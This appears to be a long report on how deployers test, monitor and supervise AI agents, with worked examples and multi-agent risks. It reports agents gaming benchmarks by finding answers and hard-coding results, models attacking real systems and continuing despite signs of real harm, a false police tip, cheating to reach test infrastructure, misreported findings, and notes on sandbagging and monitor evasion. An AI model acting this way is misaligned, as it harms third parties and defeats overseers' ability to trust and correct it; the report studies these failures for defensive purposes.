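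The shop could easily repeat the τ-bench mistake. If its scoring program only checks that no money has left the account, an agent that ignores the customer passes every case in which no refund is due. A simple way to find such faults is to run a deliberately useless agent through the test and see whether it scores close to zero.

Lenient scoring also lowers the measured failure rate by a predictable factor. If a test passes every correct run and a share f of the incorrect ones, the measured failure rate is (1 − f) times the true one. With f at 30%, an agent that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 7% of the time. To estimate f, staff have to check some of the runs that passed, though most people's instinct is to check only the failures.

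In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues examined what agents did during tests as well as how they scored. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs from several of the benchmarks for shortcuts and serious mistakes, and checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the problems in the logs are still instructive.

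In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents hard-coded plausible-looking results to get past the checks. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An ordinary web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that gives up and to one that leaks a customer's card number, but a shop would care far more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the logs to find faults in the tests. One agent supplied with τ-bench contained worked examples copied from the test questions. They discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused every one of these failures, but low scores need as much checking as high ones.

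There is little sign that benchmarks have become trustworthy since then. In its latest benchmark reviews, the research group Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while another four had too little published information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The sample is small and not random, but the results are in line with what Zhu and colleagues found.

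Using a model as the judge doesn't solve the problem for complicated work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image that GPT-5.5 submitted. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes, which a judge that can't operate the software can't do. The same page reports that the automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. That may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular piece of work is safe to send to a client.

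### When the test differs from the job

A test can be scored perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Many benchmarks compare new models with older models instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to score well on them.

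In October 2026, Epoch AI instead gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It graded the results against a rubric of what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output, so this score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A report can look finished despite a mistake like this, so someone has to go back through the experiment to find it.

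The November round tested newer versions. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. A company using the index to choose between them would have seen little difference.

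An index averages over fields, so it can hide differences between them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

But different tests of real work also produce different rankings. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Epoch's result is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ a lot on a particular employer's work. But its tasks are few and come from one research organisation, so it gives little support for the claim that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. The shop could not use either ranking to choose a model for refunds.

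Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the test focused on what models still can't do, but it makes the average score understate how well models do across Epoch's work as a whole.

Real work is difficult partly because the information is disorganized. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sets projects that would take weeks and scatters the facts across thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. That standard is strict, and later models may well do better. Still, a deployer that tests an agent on tidy files should expect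 it to do worse on a disorganized company drive.

The software around the model also affects how well an agent performs. Kapoor and colleagues compared agents built for one kind of task with a general-purpose agent that used the same models. The specialised agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a coding benchmark. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model's published score will hold in a different set-up.

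Even a test built for the right job goes out of date if the mix of cases changes. Suppose the refund agent is right on 98% of ordinary requests and 70% of disputed ones (the figures are made up). If 10% of the test cases are disputes, the agent scores 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. After Christmas, disputes might rise to 40% of requests, and the same agent would be right only 86.8% of the time. The shop could avoid this surprise by recording a separate score for each kind of request and recalculating the average whenever the mix changes.

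### When the agent recognises the test

Test environments often look artificial, and models sometimes notice, as some did in the joint exercise by AI safety institutes. This is a problem only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that expects to be graded might be unusually careful, and the test would then understate the danger. The test could also overstate the danger, because an agent that believes nothing around it is real might be reckless.

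Some security tests that went wrong in 2026 provide evidence about recklessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the open internet. Axios attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

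Even if Claude believed its instructions and thought the targets were fake, that can't fully explain its offensive actions. Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on attacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, citing "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

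Changing the signs of a test while keeping the task the same is a good method, and deployers could use it on a smaller scale. But an edited transcript is still a test, and the edit may not convince the model. The models in these incidents were also running without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and were instructed to carry out an attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible for an agent that handles refunds.

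Unusual caution is harder to study. A tester would need to know how the agent behaves when nothing suggests a test, but any attempt to find out is itself a test. The model's written reasoning can give a clue, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For ordinary business agents, nobody has a good estimate of how much recognising a test changes the results. The shop shouldn't assume the effect is zero, but it has no basis for subtracting a fixed amount from a test score.

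### The cost of realism

Using real systems makes a test more like real use, but the agent's mistakes then affect real people. This happened in an AISI security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A single run would have had about a 79% chance of not showing this behaviour. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard.

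The next set of incidents involved less specialised work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
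- getting around limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

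The suspension is reasonable, but it means tests can miss some of what an agent will do in real use. A replica of the police website would have recorded the false tip without bothering anyone, but only if a tester had thought to include a tip form. The real web is full of forms nobody thought to copy, and an agent released to the public will come across them.

The delay is at least as troubling as the tip, because a test is useful only if someone notices what happened in it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others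 as serious. That is reassuring, but few deployers could afford such a search.

### Better sandboxes, real records and gradual release

Developers can respond by making the sandbox harder to leave. Anthropic has added a classifier, a program that labels each action as it happens, to detect when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox, though it found configuration mistakes that models had made use of.

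A classifier can miss things, so it works best as a backup to a test network with no outside connection. Both measures let testers try more dangerous tasks, but they don't make the test more like real use.

Building tests from real records deals more directly with the mismatch between test and job. The shop's old refund requests contain customers' actual spelling mistakes, half-explanations and lies in roughly the right proportions. The shop could write the agent's instructions using requests up to September and test the agent on later ones, which would prevent the kind of leak that spoiled the τ-bench agent.

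Tests built from old records treat the staff's decisions as correct, but some of them were wrong. If the agent asks a question that the original employee didn't ask, the record contains no reply, so a person or another model has to invent one. The records also include only the fraud that people tried last year, not newer methods. Old records are still the best starting point for most deployers, but the tests also need some invented cases, particularly attacks.

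Gradual release is a more realistic test, because the customers and the consequences are real, but it takes a long time to reveal rare failures. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a week and gives the agent 1% of them. The 3/n rule requires 300 error-free cases to show an error rate below about 1%, which would take 30 weeks, or three weeks if the agent got 10% of the requests. The same number of customers take part either way, but the slower release gives staff more time to find a fault before it affects the next customer.

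A pilot of a shop's refund agent works only if someone checks the agent's decisions. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly anyone reports an undeserved one. A pilot that relies on complaints would therefore miss the errors that cost the shop money.

The agent can also change during or after the pilot. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind a service without telling customers. The shop could check for such changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of cases every week and investigating if the results shift.

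### What a test result can support

A confirmed failure in a test is more useful than a pass. If a shop's agent pays a forged claim in a properly scored run, it is capable of paying forged claims, and the shop can fix that before release. A pass covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

Tests are also fairly reliable for comparing two versions of an agent. If two versions of the refund agent attempt the same cases several times under the same conditions, many of the test's faults will affect both. But one version may be better at exploiting a loophole in the scoring, so someone should still read the runs where they differ.

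Tests of structural controls can support firmer conclusions. To check the £50 limit, a tester can send the payment system a request for £51 and see whether the system rejects it. The result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves or whether it suspects it is being tested, because ordinary software enforces the limit. The result holds as long as nobody changes that software and the agent has no other way to pay.

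An error rate deserves the most suspicion. Two wrong refunds in 1,000 cases give a rate of 0.2%, but allowing for chance alone, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Lenient scoring, a different mix of customers or an agent that behaves better when tested could push the true rate outside that range. The shop can reasonably use the figure to decide whether a pilot is worth trying, but not to justify removing the £1,000 daily limit, which caps the loss whatever the true error rate is.

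## What can monitoring and human supervision catch after release?

Deployers can't prevent every mistake an agent makes after release, so they have to notice mistakes early enough to stop or undo them. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a new type of fraud. But it only helps if someone acts on the alerts, and people who supervise a mostly reliable agent can easily stop checking it carefully.

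### What to record

IMDA gives three reasons to keep logs: to step in while something is going wrong, to find the cause afterwards, and to audit the agent at regular intervals. It advises deployers to decide what the logs are for before choosing what to log, and to prioritize high-risk activities such as payments and database changes.

The World Economic Forum's playbook sets a more concrete standard for consequential events. Staff should be able to work out which information and tools the agent used, which checkpoint applied, who approved the action and what happened next. Together, the two frameworks cover the items below. The examples for the online shop's refund agent are made up.

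| What to record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | The agent looks up an order, then refunds £30 | Refunds without a look-up |
| Versions | The model, instructions and refund policy in use that day | Errors that began with an update |
| Drift | The share of requests the agent approves each week | A gradual change in the agent or the customers |
| Boundary violations | The agent tries to refund £70 without approval | Manipulation or unclear instructions |
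| Near-misses | An employee stops a refund to the wrong card | A fault that could cost money next time |
| Cost | Spending on the model per request | An agent stuck in a loop |

Drift is the hardest of these to interpret. If the agent normally approves 80% of 1,000 requests a week, chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. A count from about 775 to 825 is therefore unremarkable, while 850 is worth investigating. The cause may be a batch of broken lamps rather than a change in the agent. The playbook recommends repeating the original tests at set intervals. If the agent still makes the same decisions on the old cases, the change is more likely to be in the customers' requests.

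The playbook also asks deployers to look for signs they might associate with a disloyal employee, such as collecting unusual amounts of data or passwords, trying to influence what supervisors see, persisting after a reset, and deliberately doing badly in tests. Any of these should lead to immediate containment and an investigation. File access logs can reveal unusual collection fairly easily, but deliberate underperformance is much harder to identify because a poor result looks the same whether or not the agent was trying.

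IMDA recommends monitoring an agent's conversations with users, its tool calls and the model's reasoning, so that staff can tell where a failure began. It warns that the written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Records of tool calls are better evidence, because the surrounding software logs each call when it happens.

Keeping complete records of what agents do can be impractical. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up thousands of clients a day. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and the records are spread across companies that don't share them. The non-profit Partnership on AI has found that the software frameworks used to build agents don't consistently produce the records businesses need, so a deployer should ask to see a sample log before buying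 an agent.

### From an alert to renewed authorisation

IMDA describes several ways to trigger an alert. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time. Statistical software can look for unusual behaviour that no threshold covers, and one agent can watch another.

The response should depend on how serious the alert is. Staff can look at a low-priority alert during a scheduled review, but a high-priority one may require halting the agent until someone has assessed the alert. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA suggests measures such as shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

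Here is how this might work for the furniture maker's invoice agent, in a made-up incident:

1. The agent tries three times in five minutes to pay an account that isn't on the approved list. The payment system refuses each time and logs the attempts.
2. The third refusal pauses the agent and alerts the operations owner, who manages it from day to day.
3. The operations owner withdraws the agent's access to company systems, in case an attacker is controlling it, and clerks take over the urgent invoices.
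4. Staff check everything else the agent did that day and reverse what they can.
5. An investigator traces the attempts to hidden text in a forged invoice.
6. The incident report records the cause, the effects and the planned corrections.
7. Engineers stop the agent from reading hidden text, add the forgery to the test cases and rerun the tests. The head of accounts and the finance risk manager then decide whether to authorise the agent again.

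The company lost no money, but the incident is worth investigating because the next forgery might use an approved account. A log of only completed payments would not have included the attempts.

"Rollback" can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing what it did. Engineers can often restore an earlier version quickly if they have kept it, but it may be impossible to undo actions such as sending a payment or an email.

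The approval system can fail too. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if no supervisor is available or no approval policy covers it. It also wants organisations to make sure nobody can delete records of failures, because a manager might want to remove an embarrassing record as much as an attacker would.

Finding the cause of a failure in a long log takes time. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a tool that looks for the step where a task went wrong. Its accuracy in locating failures was 23.6 percentage points higher than that of simpler methods that prompt a language model. The tool should speed up an investigation, though someone should still check the step it identifies before blaming a supplier or changing the agent.

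IMDA suggests using what monitoring finds to improve training data and tests. The playbook adds that a person should review updates before they take effect. Without that review, an attacker who learned how the system responds to incidents could deliberately cause them in order to change the agent's behaviour.

Ordinary security alerts can also catch agents. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information. This is a good reason for companies to keep their existing security systems even if they buy new tools for their agents.

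### How much monitoring does an agent need?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, argues that the amount of monitoring should depend on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Its contributors came from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and from universities and civil society.

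Real-time failure detection software follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The stakes are high for an agent that handles personal financial data or affects someone's health, and low for one that schedules meetings. Sending money, deleting records and sending messages count as irreversible actions. Agents with long-term memory, or the freedom to choose and combine tools, need more monitoring than agents that follow a fixed procedure, because their failures can be subtler and spread further.

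The report recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, since no single check catches everything. A check before payment could stop the invoice agent from paying an unapproved account, but only a check that compares payments would detect that the agent had split a bill to stay within its limit.

The three factors are useful but need to be combined carefully. Sending an email is irreversible, so a company that closely monitored every irreversible action would spend much of its effort on routine messages such as meeting reminders. It would do better to start with actions that are both irreversible and high-stakes. IMDA takes a similar approach to human approval, though not independently, since it refers readers to the same report for examples.

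Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. If an agent enters a wrong stock figure, an employee can correct it in a minute that same day. A month later, the company may have placed several orders based on that figure. Reversible actions may not need approval in advance, but they still need regular checks.

Cost seriously limits monitoring. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Tech Policy Press cites a smaller figure for one kind of check. The software Anthropic uses to detect policy violations in a model's output can raise the cost of running the model by over 20%. A deployer that budgets only for the agent may be unable to pay anyone to review its logs.

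### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless actions, but that is still about 1,000 false alerts a day. Staff therefore have to review about 1,009 alerts to find the 9 real ones. At two minutes each, this takes about 34 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day.

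The share of alerts that are genuine is bd / (bd + (1 − b)a), where b is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of those the detector catches, and a is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. In this example, about 0.9% of alerts are genuine, and catching the tenth harmful action would barely change that. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

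The company could instead check only consequential actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in the study described below were irreversible. If the same share of this company's actions is consequential, the detector checks 800 actions. Suppose those include 8 of the 10 harmful actions.

| | Detector checks all actions | Detector checks consequential actions | People review every consequential action |
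|---|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 100,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Cases for staff to review | About 1,009 | About 15 | 800 |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | About 7 | Up to 8 |
| Daily review time | About 34 hours | About 30 minutes | About 27 hours |

Checking only consequential actions makes the work manageable, and nearly half of the alerts are now genuine, but the company misses about three harmful actions a day instead of one. This may be acceptable if the extra two are minor, which depends on whether the company has identified its consequential actions correctly. Its list might not include reading customer records, for example, even though an agent could read thousands of them.

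The 0.8% figure also comes from a setting where nearly half the actions were in software engineering. A company whose agents mainly make payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, and so more to review.

If every alert paused the agent, a thousand false alarms a day would also delay a lot of legitimate work, and staff would soon want to turn the alerts off. It makes sense to pause the agent automatically only for the most serious alerts and to review a sample of the rest later.

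### How people supervise agents in practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many harmless alerts that they stop paying attention. In the example above, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time but miss every harmful action.

Approval requests create a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness, but approving so many makes it easy to approve the next one out of habit.

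Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

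This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that the experienced users caught more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these interruptions were probably about getting the work done. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it had less reason to keep using it.

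The figures for customers' agents are less encouraging, with a person involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Mistakes in complex work are often harder to find, so supervision seems to decrease where it would be most useful. A model classified these calls and sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a person, so the true figures may be lower.

The agent itself can ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions help when instructions are vague, but an agent is unlikely to ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised.

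Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its concern about delay is reasonable, since approving 100,000 actions at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that requires approval only for a few important actions, such as payments above £500.

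*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some results looked complete until researchers examined how the agent had produced them and found a shortcut or misaligned data. Those researchers were looking for faults and had the expertise to find them, which put them in a much stronger position than a clerk with 60 approvals to process in a morning.

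Passi and Singh argue that supervisors need to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is of little use if the supervisor can't tell when to press it. They also point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

Supervisors who lack these conditions can become what Passi and Singh call "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Naming an accountable person, as Singapore's framework recommends, doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh want deployers to give supervisors time, training and authority, and to secure access to the relevant records after an incident.

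Neither the laboratory work nor Anthropic's usage data measures how often a supervisor approves a harmful action. A deployer that relies on human approval needs to measure this for its own staff.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The first remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. It needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects.

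This should save users much repetitive clicking. The permanent permissions are a weak point, though, because the system has to recognise a dangerous command that resembles an approved one. GovTech instead reduced requests by letting its coding assistants run some commands freely inside a sandbox. That seems safer where possible, because the sandbox limits the damage even if nobody notices a bad command.

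IMDA recommends keeping the remaining approval requests short and stating the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, a reviewer may have to write a reason before approving or rejecting. This could slow down hasty approvals, but only if someone reads the reasons, because otherwise reviewers can paste in the same sentence each time.

IMDA suggests checking whether oversight still works by tracking the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's proposed actions. A low rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically, or that the agent is good. Suppose a clerk rejects 2 of 100 invoices, both correctly. The override rate is 2% whether those were the only wrong invoices or the clerk missed 8 others.

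Response times have a similar weakness. Two seconds is probably too short to check a complicated contract but may be enough for a routine request to read a file. Reviewers who know that managers are timing them can also wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve". Override rates and response times are better for choosing which decisions to examine than for judging reviewers. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, though such a reviewer may be the only careful one.

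Planted cases are more informative because the company knows the right answers. The furniture maker could mix forged invoices with the real requests and count how many the clerks reject. If they reject 18 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. A running total over several months would give a better estimate. The payment system must recognise planted invoices and refuse to pay them, even if a clerk approves them.

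Planting forged cases among the real ones may also help reviewers stay alert, since they have a reason to expect something wrong. But the forged cases need to be realistic and to change over time. If every one has the same misspelt company name, reviewers will learn to look for the misspelling and ignore everything else.

Rotating reviewers is another option, because a newcomer hasn't spent months watching the agent get things right. But the newcomer may know less about the suppliers and miss a detail a regular reviewer would notice. The company could get some of the benefit by keeping its regular reviewers and having a colleague independently recheck a sample of their decisions.

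### Using one AI to check another

People can read only a small share of what agents do, so companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using AI monitors alongside ordinary security monitoring as typical.

A second model could help filter out false alarms. Suppose it reviews the 1,009 daily alerts, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 8 of the 9 genuine ones. Staff would then need about two hours to read the remaining 58 or so alerts. But two monitors that use the same underlying model may make the same mistakes, so the reduction could be much smaller.

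Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces many approval requests with an automated check. In August 2026, Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the check would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. This failure rate is another reason to follow the playbook's rule that no critical limit should depend on AI oversight alone.

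Overall, AISI concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind this conclusion, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Other researchers have similar concerns about relying on a model's written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring that reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent, but says its measures are imperfect. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

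The practical approach for most deployers is to monitor actions first and treat the agent's written reasoning as extra evidence. A shop, for example, can check whether its agent paid a refund without looking up an order, whatever explanation the agent gave. But some harmful actions look harmless out of context, so monitoring actions alone will miss some of them.

Independent evaluators should test the monitors too, because a company that sees no alerts may have either well-behaved agents or a monitor that doesn't work. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside these companies to check whether the monitors cover every use of an agent and would detect a serious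 failure.

A small deployer can do a simpler version by running known failures through its monitor. This gives an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses, but known failures may be easier to spot than unknown ones. For this reason, AISI treats its monitor's count of cheating attempts as a minimum, even after testing the monitor on examples that people had identified.

### Logs and privacy

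A log that lets staff reconstruct every action also contains a lot of personal information. The shop's log might include a customer's address, card details and the illness that made them return a product. If nobody can delete the log, that information stays in it, and an attacker who gets into the log may find more than the agent could access at any one time.

The shop can reduce this risk by logging an order number instead of the whole order, and by masking card numbers before they reach the log. It could keep full conversations separately for a limited period and let only investigators open them. The permanent record would contain the tool calls, amounts and approvals. Some investigations would be harder after the shop deletes the conversations, so it should keep conversations connected to an incident for longer.

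Anthropic's study of agent use shows how stronger privacy protection can limit monitoring. The researchers used a tool that groups similar activity, and they couldn't manually inspect the underlying data. The tool also leaves out groups with too few customers, which protects people who might otherwise be identifiable but could also hide a rare and dangerous use. These limits are acceptable in a study of general patterns, but a deployer investigating a particular payment needs the individual record.

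A log of each clerk's response times and rejected requests could help a company find out whether clerks properly check requests before approving them, but a manager could also use it to push clerks to work faster. The company can reduce this risk by reporting response times only for the whole team and keeping them out of performance reviews. It should also tell clerks that it plants test cases, without identifying them.

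## What changes when agents from different organisations interact?

A company can test, authorise and monitor each of its agents and still be surprised by what they do together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives the hypothetical example of a retailer with two agents. One must keep products in stock, and the other must limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders generously, so the cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products, even though both agents are meeting their targets.

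Testing either agent alone would probably have missed this, because the stock agent only began splitting orders in response to the other agent's rule. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A company with n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 agents make 1,225 pairs. Larger groups and the order in which the agents act add further cases.

The World Economic Forum's playbook acknowledges that a system made entirely of certified parts can still breach policy. It also warns of faults that a single agent can't have, such as deadlock, where two agents each wait for the other to act first.

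The retailer could fix its problem because it owns both agents and can read both logs. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can see the whole exchange or change both agents' limits.

### Five ways a group of agents can fail

The stock and cash agents are an example of conflict, one of five problems that IMDA describes. The examples of sprawl, miscoordination and collusion below are made up.

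| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sprawl | Agents multiply without central management | An agent that nobody remembers owning keeps sending customers last year's prices |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal take actions that don't fit together | Two agents try to fix a double booking, and each cancels a different one |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals get in each other's way | A support agent offers refunds to settle complaints, and a revenue agent blocks them |
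| Collusion | Agents cooperate when they should compete | Two shops' pricing agents stop undercutting each other |
| Cascading failure | Other agents build on one agent's mistake | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book lorries to match |

The categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion come from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Reid and colleagues cite that report and discuss all three under mixed motives, but treat cascading failure separately. IMDA in turn cites the Gradient Institute, so the overlap between the three documents is not independent confirmation. Neither earlier report lists agent sprawl among its main failure modes. Sprawl is a record-keeping problem, and the central tracking of agents that IMDA recommends would largely solve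 it.

The definitions also changed. Hammond and colleagues reserve "miscoordination" for agents that have the same goal, while IMDA's example is of agents that interpret a request differently and so work towards different goals. This matters because better communication can fix miscoordination, but two agents can understand each other perfectly and still have incompatible goals. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, whereas more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

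One experiment showed miscoordination between two models that both had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but a newer model could face the same problem if it had no time to communicate with the other driver.

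As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. An agent gains immediately by taking a little extra, but everyone loses if they all do it. Of the 15 language models tested, even the best avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs.

The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, though this software was simpler than today's agents. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to collude, so investigators may find no agreement to prosecute.

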